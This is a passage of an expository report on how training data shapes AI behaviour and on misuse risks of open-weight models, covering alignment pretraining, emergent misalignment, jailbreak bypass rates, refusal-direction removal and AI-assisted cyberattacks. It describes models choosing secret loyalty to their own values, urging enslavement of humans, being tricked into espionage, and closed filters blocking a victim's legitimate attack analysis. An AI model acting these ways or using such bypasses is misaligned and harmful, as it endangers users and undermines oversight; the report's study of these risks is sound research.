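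With ordinary generation, the starting point made no clear difference to how well models resisted jailbreak prompts that an algorithm had optimised to break each one. With SafeBeam, the models that started at 20 or 60 percent resisted these prompts best, although on the other tests SafeBeam had worked best with models that started at the beginning. A developer could reasonably conclude that including some harmful material, suitably explained, is better than including none, and that the exact starting point matters less than including it.

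Delaying the new data did not make the models more capable. Average scores on seven ordinary benchmarks ranged from 35.6 to 37.2 percent, and the model trained on the new data from the start scored highest.

### Text about AI

Web crawls contain novels about murderous computers, news stories about chatbots that threatened people, and research papers on how an AI system might deceive its developers. A chatbot's training tells it that it is an AI. Some researchers worry that it will then act as the AIs in its training text do, an idea known as self-fulfilling misalignment. (A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users would reject.)

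Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how data selection changes a model's behaviour by training four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on an ordinary filtered web corpus, with its usual share of text about AI. For the second, they used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with fiction about evil machines, which cut about 9 percent of the pretraining data. The third and fourth were trained on the ordinary corpus plus invented articles, stories and papers, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The invented texts for one model described AIs that misbehaved under pressure, and those for the other described AIs that considered misbehaving and chose not to.

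The team then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to its own values. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action. The invented documents covered the situations in the first results column but not those in the second.

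| Training text | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and it worked on situations that the documents had not covered.

The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model choosing at random between two options would take the misaligned action half the time, so 51 percent is about what chance would produce. On the other situations, the extra stories of misbehaviour made no difference. The second model provides better evidence, because it improved when the team removed the ordinary discussion of AI from its training data.

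Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, while the model trained with good examples did so 9 percent of the time, so the good examples still helped after post-training. The model trained with extra stories of misbehaviour had been worse than the ordinary one before post-training but was better afterwards. The researchers think post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model represents clearly, much as Li's team argued about toxicity.

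The result depended on when the invented documents were added. In other versions, the team added them only in midtraining (the last 9 percent of training) or in a final stage of one billion tokens. Late documents had the strongest effect on the base models, whether the examples were good or bad, and late bad examples could leave a model worse even after post-training. Adding good examples late worked nearly as well as including them throughout. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for the model trained on them only at the end, which used a tenth as many invented tokens.

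The gain came with a small drop of two to four percentage points on ordinary benchmarks. It is uncertain whether the gain would carry over to a capable agent. The models only had to choose the better of two described actions, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task, and they were too weak for a more realistic test. Their post-training also left out the long reinforcement learning that developers now use to teach reasoning, which might overwrite what the models learned from the documents.

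### Image models

Filtering out bad examples looks more clearly helpful for image generators than for text generators. Text generators can learn from a bad example that comes with an explanation, but image generators benefit less from one because nobody expects them to explain or refuse. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image model several times on data that differed only in size and in the share of unsafe pictures, such as nudity, violence, weapons and self-harm. They then had each model produce 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content.

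| Unsafe training images | Unsafe output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Most of the increase in unsafe output came from the first few percent of unsafe training data. When 1.2 percent of the training data was unsafe, 20.6 percent of the model's output was unsafe. The researchers call this a 17-fold amplification, but that overstates the data's effect, because the model trained on no unsafe images already produced 16.6 percent unsafe output. On harmless prompts, about 1 percent of every model's output was unsafe, so only people trying to get unsafe images would have noticed the difference.

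The team also asked whether the number of unsafe images matters or their share. They put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a set of eight million and a set of one million. Unsafe output was 20.6 percent with the large set and 26.2 with the small one, so the share seems to matter. There is a catch, however. Each training run showed the model 25.6 million images in total:

25.6 million / 7.94 million ≈ 3 showings of each image in the large set

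25.6 million / 1 million ≈ 26 showings in the small set

The model trained on the small set had seen each unsafe picture eight times as often. To test whether this repetition or the share of unsafe images explained the results, Friedrich and colleagues took a training set with 0.6 percent unsafe images and trained a model on it for twice as long. The model's unsafe output rose only from 18.4 to 18.8 percent, which suggests that the share matters more.

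It is harder to explain why a model trained on no unsafe images still produced so many. Mistakes by the classifier that sorted the data explain only some of them. When the team kept only images that four different classifiers all considered safe, unsafe output fell to 13.6 percent. With real photographs from the web instead of synthetic images, it rose to 23.1 percent. The researchers think the model combines harmless parts into harmful wholes. For example, a model that can draw a knife, a frightened person and red liquid can draw most of a violent scene. Replacing the component that interprets the prompt with one trained to ignore unsafe meanings lowered the figure to 9.6 percent, the best result in the study.

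Finally, they fine-tuned the models on a small collection of safe, attractive images. Unsafe output rose in every case, and at the largest scale it rose most for the cleanest model, from 16.6 to 25.3 percent. The most contaminated model at that scale still produced more unsafe output than the cleanest, but the gap shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points. A plausible reason for the increase is that fine-tuning taught the models to draw everything more realistically, including unsafe content.

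Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality, so there is little reason not to do it. But people often fine-tune open image models, and most of them want better-looking images.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that bad data can cause bad behaviour that doesn't resemble it, unlike in the experiments so far. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned. For example, it said that AIs should enslave people, or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

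A second experiment suggests why fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned. The researchers kept the same code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for flawed code for a class on computer security. A model fine-tuned on those examples did not become broadly misaligned. The code itself seems to have mattered less than what the assistant's behaviour implied about its character. Someone who secretly gives a trusting customer dangerous code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, and a model trained on text about many such people may learn to imitate the whole character more easily than a single bad habit. Maini's team relied on a similar principle when it added explanations to harmful pages.

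Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data damages its answers to some questions more than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before this fine-tuning could partly predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards, so some of the pattern is present before the model is trained on the bad data. They also varied the pace of training to look for a model that had learned the narrow task equally well without the broader damage, but found no strong example.

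If earlier training shapes the damage, better pretraining data might prevent it. Tice's team tested this by adding documents about well-behaved AIs to the pretraining data, but the documents did not protect the models. Methods that act during or after fine-tuning have worked better so far.

The damage is often easy to reverse. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples largely restored its behaviour. But such a recovery may be incomplete in ways a tester would miss. In the experiments by Clarke's team described earlier, adding normal examples confined the bad behaviour to one prompt.

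Emergent misalignment is hard for curators to catch because the training examples that cause it look ordinary. A toxicity filter would pass all 6,000 of them, since they contain no insults, threats or dangerous biology. A reviewer would need to understand the code well enough to find the security flaws. Many programmers also write insecure code by mistake, so most collections of programming answers probably contain some. Publishing post-training data would let security specialists look for such code, and this data is much easier to check than a pretraining corpus because it contains only a few thousand to a few million examples.

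### Dose, timing and persistence

The amount of data needed to change a model's behaviour varies too much between experiments to give a general rule. For backdoors, a fixed number of documents was enough regardless of how much clean text surrounded them. In the image experiments, the share of unsafe data mattered more than the number of unsafe images. The difference may arise because hardly any other text contradicts what a model learns about a rare trigger, whereas millions of ordinary examples also teach it how to draw people or answer questions. A small amount of data can still change general behaviour if it directly targets that behaviour. In the late version of Tice's experiment, for example, invented documents made up less than 0.1% of all the training tokens.

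Both studies of language models found that developers do not need to include the new data from the start of training, so a team can take an existing base model and add the data at the end. At the rental price used earlier, a final stage of one billion tokens on a model the size of Tice's would cost less than $60, so anyone with the weights could also afford to add a stage full of bad examples. Tice's team did not test whether this would undo the benefit of earlier good examples.

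The studies also differ in how much training came after the data selection, and in how much of the material other researchers can use.

| Study | Later training | What remained | Public material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Practice on labelled posts | Weaker recognition of toxic text | Source corpora |
| Li and colleagues | Fine-tuning or paired answers | Lower toxicity than with clean data | Source datasets, OLMo's code |
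| Maini and colleagues | Safety training, then mathematics | About half the rate of harmful compliance | Model, classifier, rewritten data |
| Sam and colleagues | Safety training, then mathematics | An advantage for adding the new data | Rewritten data |
| Tice and colleagues | Standard post-training | The benefit of good examples; harm only from late bad ones | Models, data and tests |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Fine-tuning on safe images | About 70 percent of the gap | Models (on application), source images |
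| Betley and colleagues | A few hundred good examples (in OpenAI's tests) | Little of the misalignment | Fine-tuning data, an open-weight version |

In all these cases, the later training was harmless or meant to help, so the results are most relevant to ordinary users who adapt an open model and do not want to damage it by accident.

Open releases made much of this research possible. Tice's team used the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* as its baseline, so it did not have to pretrain its own. Li's team could change one ingredient of OLMo's training because Ai2 had published the recipe. Even so, each of Tice's full training runs took about 20,000 processor-hours, or $40,000 at the same rental price. The model being trained had only about a seventieth as many parameters as Beam.

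## What changes for misuse once weights are public

A company that sells access to a closed model can look for people who misuse it and cut them off. A developer that publishes its model's weights loses that control over anyone who downloads them, whether or not it also publishes the training data. It is harder to tell how much this adds to the harm attackers could do anyway, and until recently few researchers had tried to measure it.

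### Safeguards that need control of access

A closed model runs on servers that the developer or a licensed host controls, so every request and answer passes through them. Most safeguards on closed models depend on this.

| Safeguard | While the developer controls access | Once anyone can run the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Software checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones | Users can leave the filters out |
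| Monitoring | The company can spot an account that is probing dozens of networks | The company sees nothing |
| Registration and bans | The company can limit risky abilities to known customers and close accounts | Nobody needs an account |
| Repairs | The company can fix a weakness for all users at once | Old copies keep the weakness |
| Withdrawal | The company can switch the model off | Copies stay in circulation |

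These safeguards often fail on closed models too. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* points out that asking a model to find flaws in a program is not necessarily misuse, so a company may mistake an attacker's requests for a customer's security check.

Some monitoring can continue after release. Many people use open models through hosting services, which know what model each customer is running and could cooperate with the model's developer. But an attacker can rent processors from a general cloud company, which normally does not know what its customers are computing. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 320 gigabytes, half the memory of a server with eight H100 processors. Renting such a server costs $16 an hour at the price used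 earlier for retraining.

A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but a little fine-tuning can remove it, and people who don't know how to fine-tune a model can download a copy that someone else has already altered. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data gives longer-lasting protection, with the limits described earlier.

An attacker often does not need to alter the model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave GLM-5.3's predecessor 30 requests for hacking help that stated a criminal purpose. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of them, even when the testers used published jailbreaks. It refused none of ten other tasks, which involved writing an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) but had no openly malicious purpose. The same model refused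 none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI treats its refusal tests as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse an open model, because it varied only the wording of its requests and did not change the weights.

### The marginal-risk framework

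Even without working safeguards, an open model may have a low marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and their colleagues proposed six steps for estimating it. Here they are with the example of a gang that uses an open model to write scam emails:

1. Threat: say who would do what, and with what resources. A small gang sends emails that imitate each victim's bank.
2. Existing risk: work out what happens without open models. Gangs already write such emails by hand.
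3. Existing defences: list what already stops them. Mail services filter messages, and banks ask customers to confirm large payments.
4. Evidence of marginal risk: find out what open models add. More people may lose money, or the filters may catch the new emails just as they caught the old ones.
5. Ease of defence: consider how people could respond to the added risk. Mail services might train better filters, perhaps with the same models.
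6. Uncertainty and assumptions: state what the estimate depends on, such as scam emails not becoming much more convincing next year.

The researchers then scored seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Four gave no evidence for the fourth step, which matters most to the argument over open models. A study of biological risk, for example, showed that a language model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was on the internet. Kapoor's team judged these studies insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong.

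They also worked through two cases themselves. For software that finds security flaws automatically, they judged the marginal risk in early 2024 to be low, because attackers had used other automated tools for years and the team knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open model.

The team's findings on fake sexual images of real people were very different. It found considerable marginal risk, clear evidence of harm and no good way to stop people using the models that had already been released. Such images existed before open models (one bot on the messaging service Telegram had made more than 100,000), but with an open image generator, people could fine-tune a model on photographs of a particular person and pass it on to others with no technical skill. Some of these generators run on a phone.

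As its creators say, the framework does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It can also miss risk that builds up over successive releases. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the best one already available, each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total keeps rising. Moonshot made this kind of argument for Kimi K3.1 Pro by comparing it with a similar model from DeepSeek.

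The US government took much the same approach in 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI had required the Department of Commerce to report on models with widely available weights, and the department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published its findings that July. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting such models or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, assess it against defined thresholds, and act if the risks became serious enough, possibly by restricting access to the weights.

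That advice seems sound for the models of the time, but it depends on someone doing the monitoring and having results before the weights are released.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Testing an open model as released reveals little about what a determined attacker could do with it. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore tried to make the most harmful version they could. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which cut refusals almost to zero. To improve its biology skills, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web. To improve its hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" problems, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text.

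The altered model did worse in both fields than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" level of risk. It was slightly better than other open-weight models at some of the biology tests but did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI cited these findings as part of its reason for going ahead with the release.

This is close to what Kapoor's team had asked for. The test measures the model after an attack on its safeguards and compares it with what people could already get. OpenAI had a reason to want a reassuring result, but it also had more computing power and knew the model better than almost any attacker would. A more serious weakness is that OpenAI ran the test once, with 2025 methods, whereas people will be able to fine-tune gpt-oss for as long as copies exist. The result also can't reassure anyone about later models. By the summer of 2026, the best open-weight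 models were much better at hacking than the ones in OpenAI's comparison.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Most recent evidence on open models concerns hacking, because testers can measure it safely in simulated networks. A common measure is how many months it takes for an open-weight model to match a closed model's hacking ability. Defenders can use those months to prepare, while the closed model's developer can still monitor who uses that ability.

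AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in cyber capability. The gap was six to ten months in AISI's unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher, ranging in difficulty from the level of a technically minded novice to that of an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier. The higher figure comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven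 months older, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI puts less weight on the network result because it has only a few such simulations. A model may also get stuck because it loses track of a long plan, so failing the simulation is weak evidence that it lacks hacking knowledge.

The open models were cheaper too. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on the network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, the open model was again much cheaper:

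| Comparison | Closed model, per task | Open model, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

An attacker with $1,000 could therefore make about 80 attempts at such a task with Opus 4.5 and about 3,600 with V4-Pro. Cheap attempts matter most when failure has no consequences, such as when someone searches a program for flaws on their own computer, and less against a company that would notice the first few failed break-ins.

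The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated network attack called "The Last Ones" shortly before its weights were released (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one attempt out of ten. At that rate, someone who made ten new attempts would have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. But the simulated network has no staff trying to stop the intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institutes conclude only that K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks to which someone has already given it access.

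They also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. A model earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the browser to running any program the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, but K3 never reached the last and most dangerous stage, which the best closed models reached for about 20 of the 41 flaws. A lag of a few months can therefore mean that a model can crash a browser but not take over the computer.

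Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single index. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model at hacking, had reached the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier. The gap in general ability was smaller, averaging four months since January according to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so October's figure does not mean that the gap had grown since July.

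All these estimates compare the best open models with the best closed models, tested without their filters. This is the right way to measure ability, but the gap may be smaller for a criminal choosing between models, because the closed models available to the public have filters and the most capable versions may not be available at all.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and gave selected security firms access first. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese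 lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring run on Z.ai's servers, so only the training is in the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used the model after release. The two-week delay helped the firms with early access, but it was short compared with a gap of several months, and it could only postpone the loss of screening and monitoring.

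In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 did much better than earlier open models but worse than the best closed ones. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives its ExploitBench score as 54.4 percent, compared with 78.0 for Anthropic's Mythos 5. In another test, with a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that Z.ai calculated the ExploitBench score by pooling what the model achieved over three versions of each task. Pooling can only raise a score, so the 54.4 can't be compared directly with the 24 that the two institutes measured for GLM-5.2.

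CAISI's assessment of 17 September called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

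Anthropic published the harshest judgement of the safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed them 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

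Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and it gains if customers or governments come to distrust open weights. It also chose the techniques and tested its own product as the comparison. I therefore give more weight to the findings that others have confirmed. CAISI and Irregular support Anthropic's claims about the model's ability. CAISI and SaferAI had found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2's safeguards, though neither result is about GLM-5.3.

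The bypass rates may also matter less than they seem, because they apply to GLM-5.3 as Z.ai released it. Someone who can run the weights could remove the refusals altogether, so a skilled attacker would have gotten almost as much help from a model with a bypass rate of 5 percent. Better refusals would mainly have hindered people without that skill, and only until altered copies appeared.

An Epoch AI experiment comes closer to measuring marginal risk. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, the corrected source code is public before users receive the update. A skilled programmer can compare the old and new code, work out what was wrong and attack users who are still waiting. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 do this in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. For six Firefox releases, it produced exploits that worked after a single click by the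 victim, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

People could always build exploits from software fixes, but few had the expertise. Closed models could do it too. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. But Anthropic had limited that model to trusted defenders, while anyone can download GLM-5.3. So an attacker with $1,000 and no special training in reverse engineering gained an ability that was hard to get before. Epoch AI did not measure whether attackers have used it. Installing fixes sooner after their release would remove much of the danger.

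In 2024, Kapoor's team judged that open models added little risk in this area. The team explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Defenders still get the best models first, but the last assumption looks much weaker after the Firefox experiment. However, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without the most advanced models, so not every flaw those models find counts as added risk.

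The evidence is thinner for biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but the test did not check whether the answers were right. The result shows that a safeguard is missing, but not that anyone could do more with the answers than with a library. Two studies from early 2024 found that models gave no significant advantage over the internet, though the models they used were far weaker than today's.

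### What attackers have done

Some of the best-documented attacks with AI used closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers told Claude that it was working for a security firm on a legitimate test, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in for a few decisions. A small number of the break-ins succeeded. Claude also reported finding passwords that did not work, which slowed the attackers down.

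A few months earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In both cases the company closed the accounts and shared what it knew with the authorities.

Attackers have used open models as well. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described a malicious program, LAMEHUG, that used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder to generate commands for collecting files from infected computers. The team linked the program, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military intelligence unit. LAMEHUG sent its requests to a copy of the model on Hugging Face, which could in principle have noticed them. According to Axios, the security company Dream reported in August 2026 that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is a program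 that directs a model, and open-source agents can also direct closed models, so this case alone is weak evidence about public weights.

The clearest harm from open models still involves images. The fake sexual pictures that Kapoor's team described had real victims, and Thiel blamed models built on Stable Diffusion for most of the harm connected with the LAION-5B dataset. Closed image models can cause the same kind of harm when their developers allow it. Around the beginning of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, xAI's closed model, to undress real women in large numbers of photographs. xAI restricted the feature after an outcry and several official investigations, but nobody could have restricted the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's own computers in the same way.

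Counting reported cases would be a poor way to compare the misuse of open and closed models. Anthropic could describe the espionage campaign in detail because the attackers' requests had passed through its servers. If the same group had run an open model on its own machines, investigators would have seen only the break-ins and might not have known that AI was involved. Well-documented attacks with open models are scarce, but such attacks could still be either rare or common.

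### Exposure as a deterrent

People who attack through a hosted model leave a record of what they tried, along with payment details and network addresses. The host can warn the victims, and other companies can learn the attackers' methods. This risk of exposure gives cautious criminals some reason to avoid hosted models, but they don't face it when they run open weights privately. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this makes privately run models especially useful to criminals, whose business involves many different tasks an AI agent could help with.

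The espionage campaign supports only part of the argument. Monitoring caught the group, but the risk of being caught had not deterred it from using Claude, even though it could have downloaded an open model. Presumably Claude's advantage over open models was worth the risk. It would be less worth the risk now. On AISI's simulated network, the open model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out about two months after Anthropic discovered the campaign. If that result carries over to real attacks, a group can now get the abilities Claude had in September 2025 without a provider monitoring its use.

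Others reply that AI capabilities spread no matter what any one company does. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments improve the security of public and private systems and worry less about guardrails and export bans, to prepare for a time when everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk.

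The gap measurements suggest that this is right about the direction. Such models may take longer to reach personal computers than data centres. *Open-weight models* gives Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within about a year. But "anyway" leaves out the developers who make each ability public, and the first to release a model at a given level adds far more risk than the second. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 closed, attackers would have had to use weaker open models until a rival released something similar. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared within months, so the delay might have been short.

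Those months help only if defenders use them. Fasano's team says the limited release of Mythos Preview let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before comparable models were widely available. But finding a flaw protects no one until the software's owners fix it and users install the fix. Six months would make little difference to a hospital that updates its computers once a year.

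Advocates of hosted models tend to overlook a drawback of monitoring. A company that can read an attacker's requests can also read those of a journalist, a doctor or a foreign government. Some of those users choose open weights for that reason, and no technical measure gives them privacy without also giving it to attackers.

### Whether this applies to fully open models

Almost all of this evidence concerns models whose developers publish the weights and little else. Developers of fully open models such as OLMo and Apertus lose the same control as the developer of GLM-5.3, because the loss comes from publishing the weights. The marginal risk is probably much smaller, though, because fully open models trail the best open-weight ones, as Feuer found for Marin, and those trail closed models. A criminal who wants help with hacking can download GLM-5.3 for free, and public training data is no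 reason to choose a weaker model. This is an inference from general ability, since no tests of fully open models comparable to those of AISI and CAISI seem to have been published.

This argument holds only for harms that need a very capable model. Someone who wants to make fake sexual images or send crude scam emails can do so with a model several years old. The first widely used version of Stable Diffusion was unusually open for its time, with public weights and code and training images taken from a public list, but this openness did not protect the people depicted in fake sexual images.

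This could also change as fully open projects grow. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model is larger than GLM-5.3, although it was trained on fewer tokens than some leading models and still needs post-training. If a fully open model ever became the best model at hacking, releasing it would carry the same marginal risk as releasing GLM-5.3 did.

Publishing training material as well as weights might add to the risk of misuse. GLM-5.3's notable gains came from post-training, in which the model practised finding security flaws. If a developer published such exercises and the code for running them, others could use them to train any base model, including stronger ones. Post-training data for ordinary conversation does not raise this concern, so an otherwise fully open developer could still have good reason to withhold hacking exercises.

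## What defenders gain from open models, and whether flaws can be repaired

The weights that help an attacker can also help people who study AI or defend computers. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, led an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), admits that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argues that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

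### Research that needs the weights

Someone who can only send a model questions may learn that it refuses a request, but not how it produces the refusal. Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal activity produces its answers. They need to read and change that activity, which usually requires access to the model's weights.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal training had left the same weak point in 13 open-weight chat models from several companies. They recorded each model's activity on harmful and harmless requests and calculated the average difference, which gave them a "direction" for refusal. Removing that direction from a model's activity made it answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

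Developers can use this finding to make refusals more robust, but anyone with the weights can also use it to remove them cheaply. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

According to Zingg and colleagues, much of what researchers know about language models' weaknesses comes from research on open weights that also applied to closed models. Some attacks developed on open weights work on unrelated models, so developers of closed models learn of a weakness but also face a new threat. The developer of a closed model could give outside researchers access to its weights, but it would choose which ones. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 let anyone with enough computing power do safety research on a model close to the frontier.

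### Private use and cheap scanning

Hospitals and law firms may be unable to send their records to an AI company, but they can keep those records on their own computers if they run an open model there. A company that watches for misuse has a reason to keep what its customers send. Anthropic keeps customer data from Claude Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers open models important for analysing sensitive data, for regulated work and for authorised security tests.

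Closed models' safeguards can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, its questions triggered closed models' security filters, so it used an open model instead, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Filters cannot easily distinguish an attacker from a victim who pastes in the attacker's commands. Providers can exempt vetted security teams, but a team may not have time to apply during an emergency.

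Open models also make it cheaper to search software for flaws. At the prices in AISI's comparison, a volunteer project could run about 45 times as many short checks on its code with DeepSeek V4-Pro as with Claude Opus 4.5 for the same money, although the cheaper model might miss harder flaws. Attackers pay the same low price and need only one flaw that the defenders missed, but defenders have the advantage of being able to scan the code before they publish it.

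### Access that nobody can withdraw

On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Harvey (2026) reports in *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* that Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model, as opposed to the chips used to train one.

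The government's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, essentially by asking it to read a particular program and fix any flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic falls short or circumstances change.

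Customers lost access to the models for nearly three weeks over a dispute they had no part in. A company running an open model on its own machines would not have been affected. Z.ai, a competitor, released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as available across borders. Another competitor, Japan's Sakana, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence. The order may explain the advertising, but training a model takes longer than a day.

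Anyone with a copy of an open model can keep using it, but a country that cannot train its own models still depends on others for newer ones. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that Beijing appears to be considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, which could cut off the supply of new weights. Zingg and colleagues add that obtaining a model is often easier than finding the energy, data centres and expertise to run it at scale.

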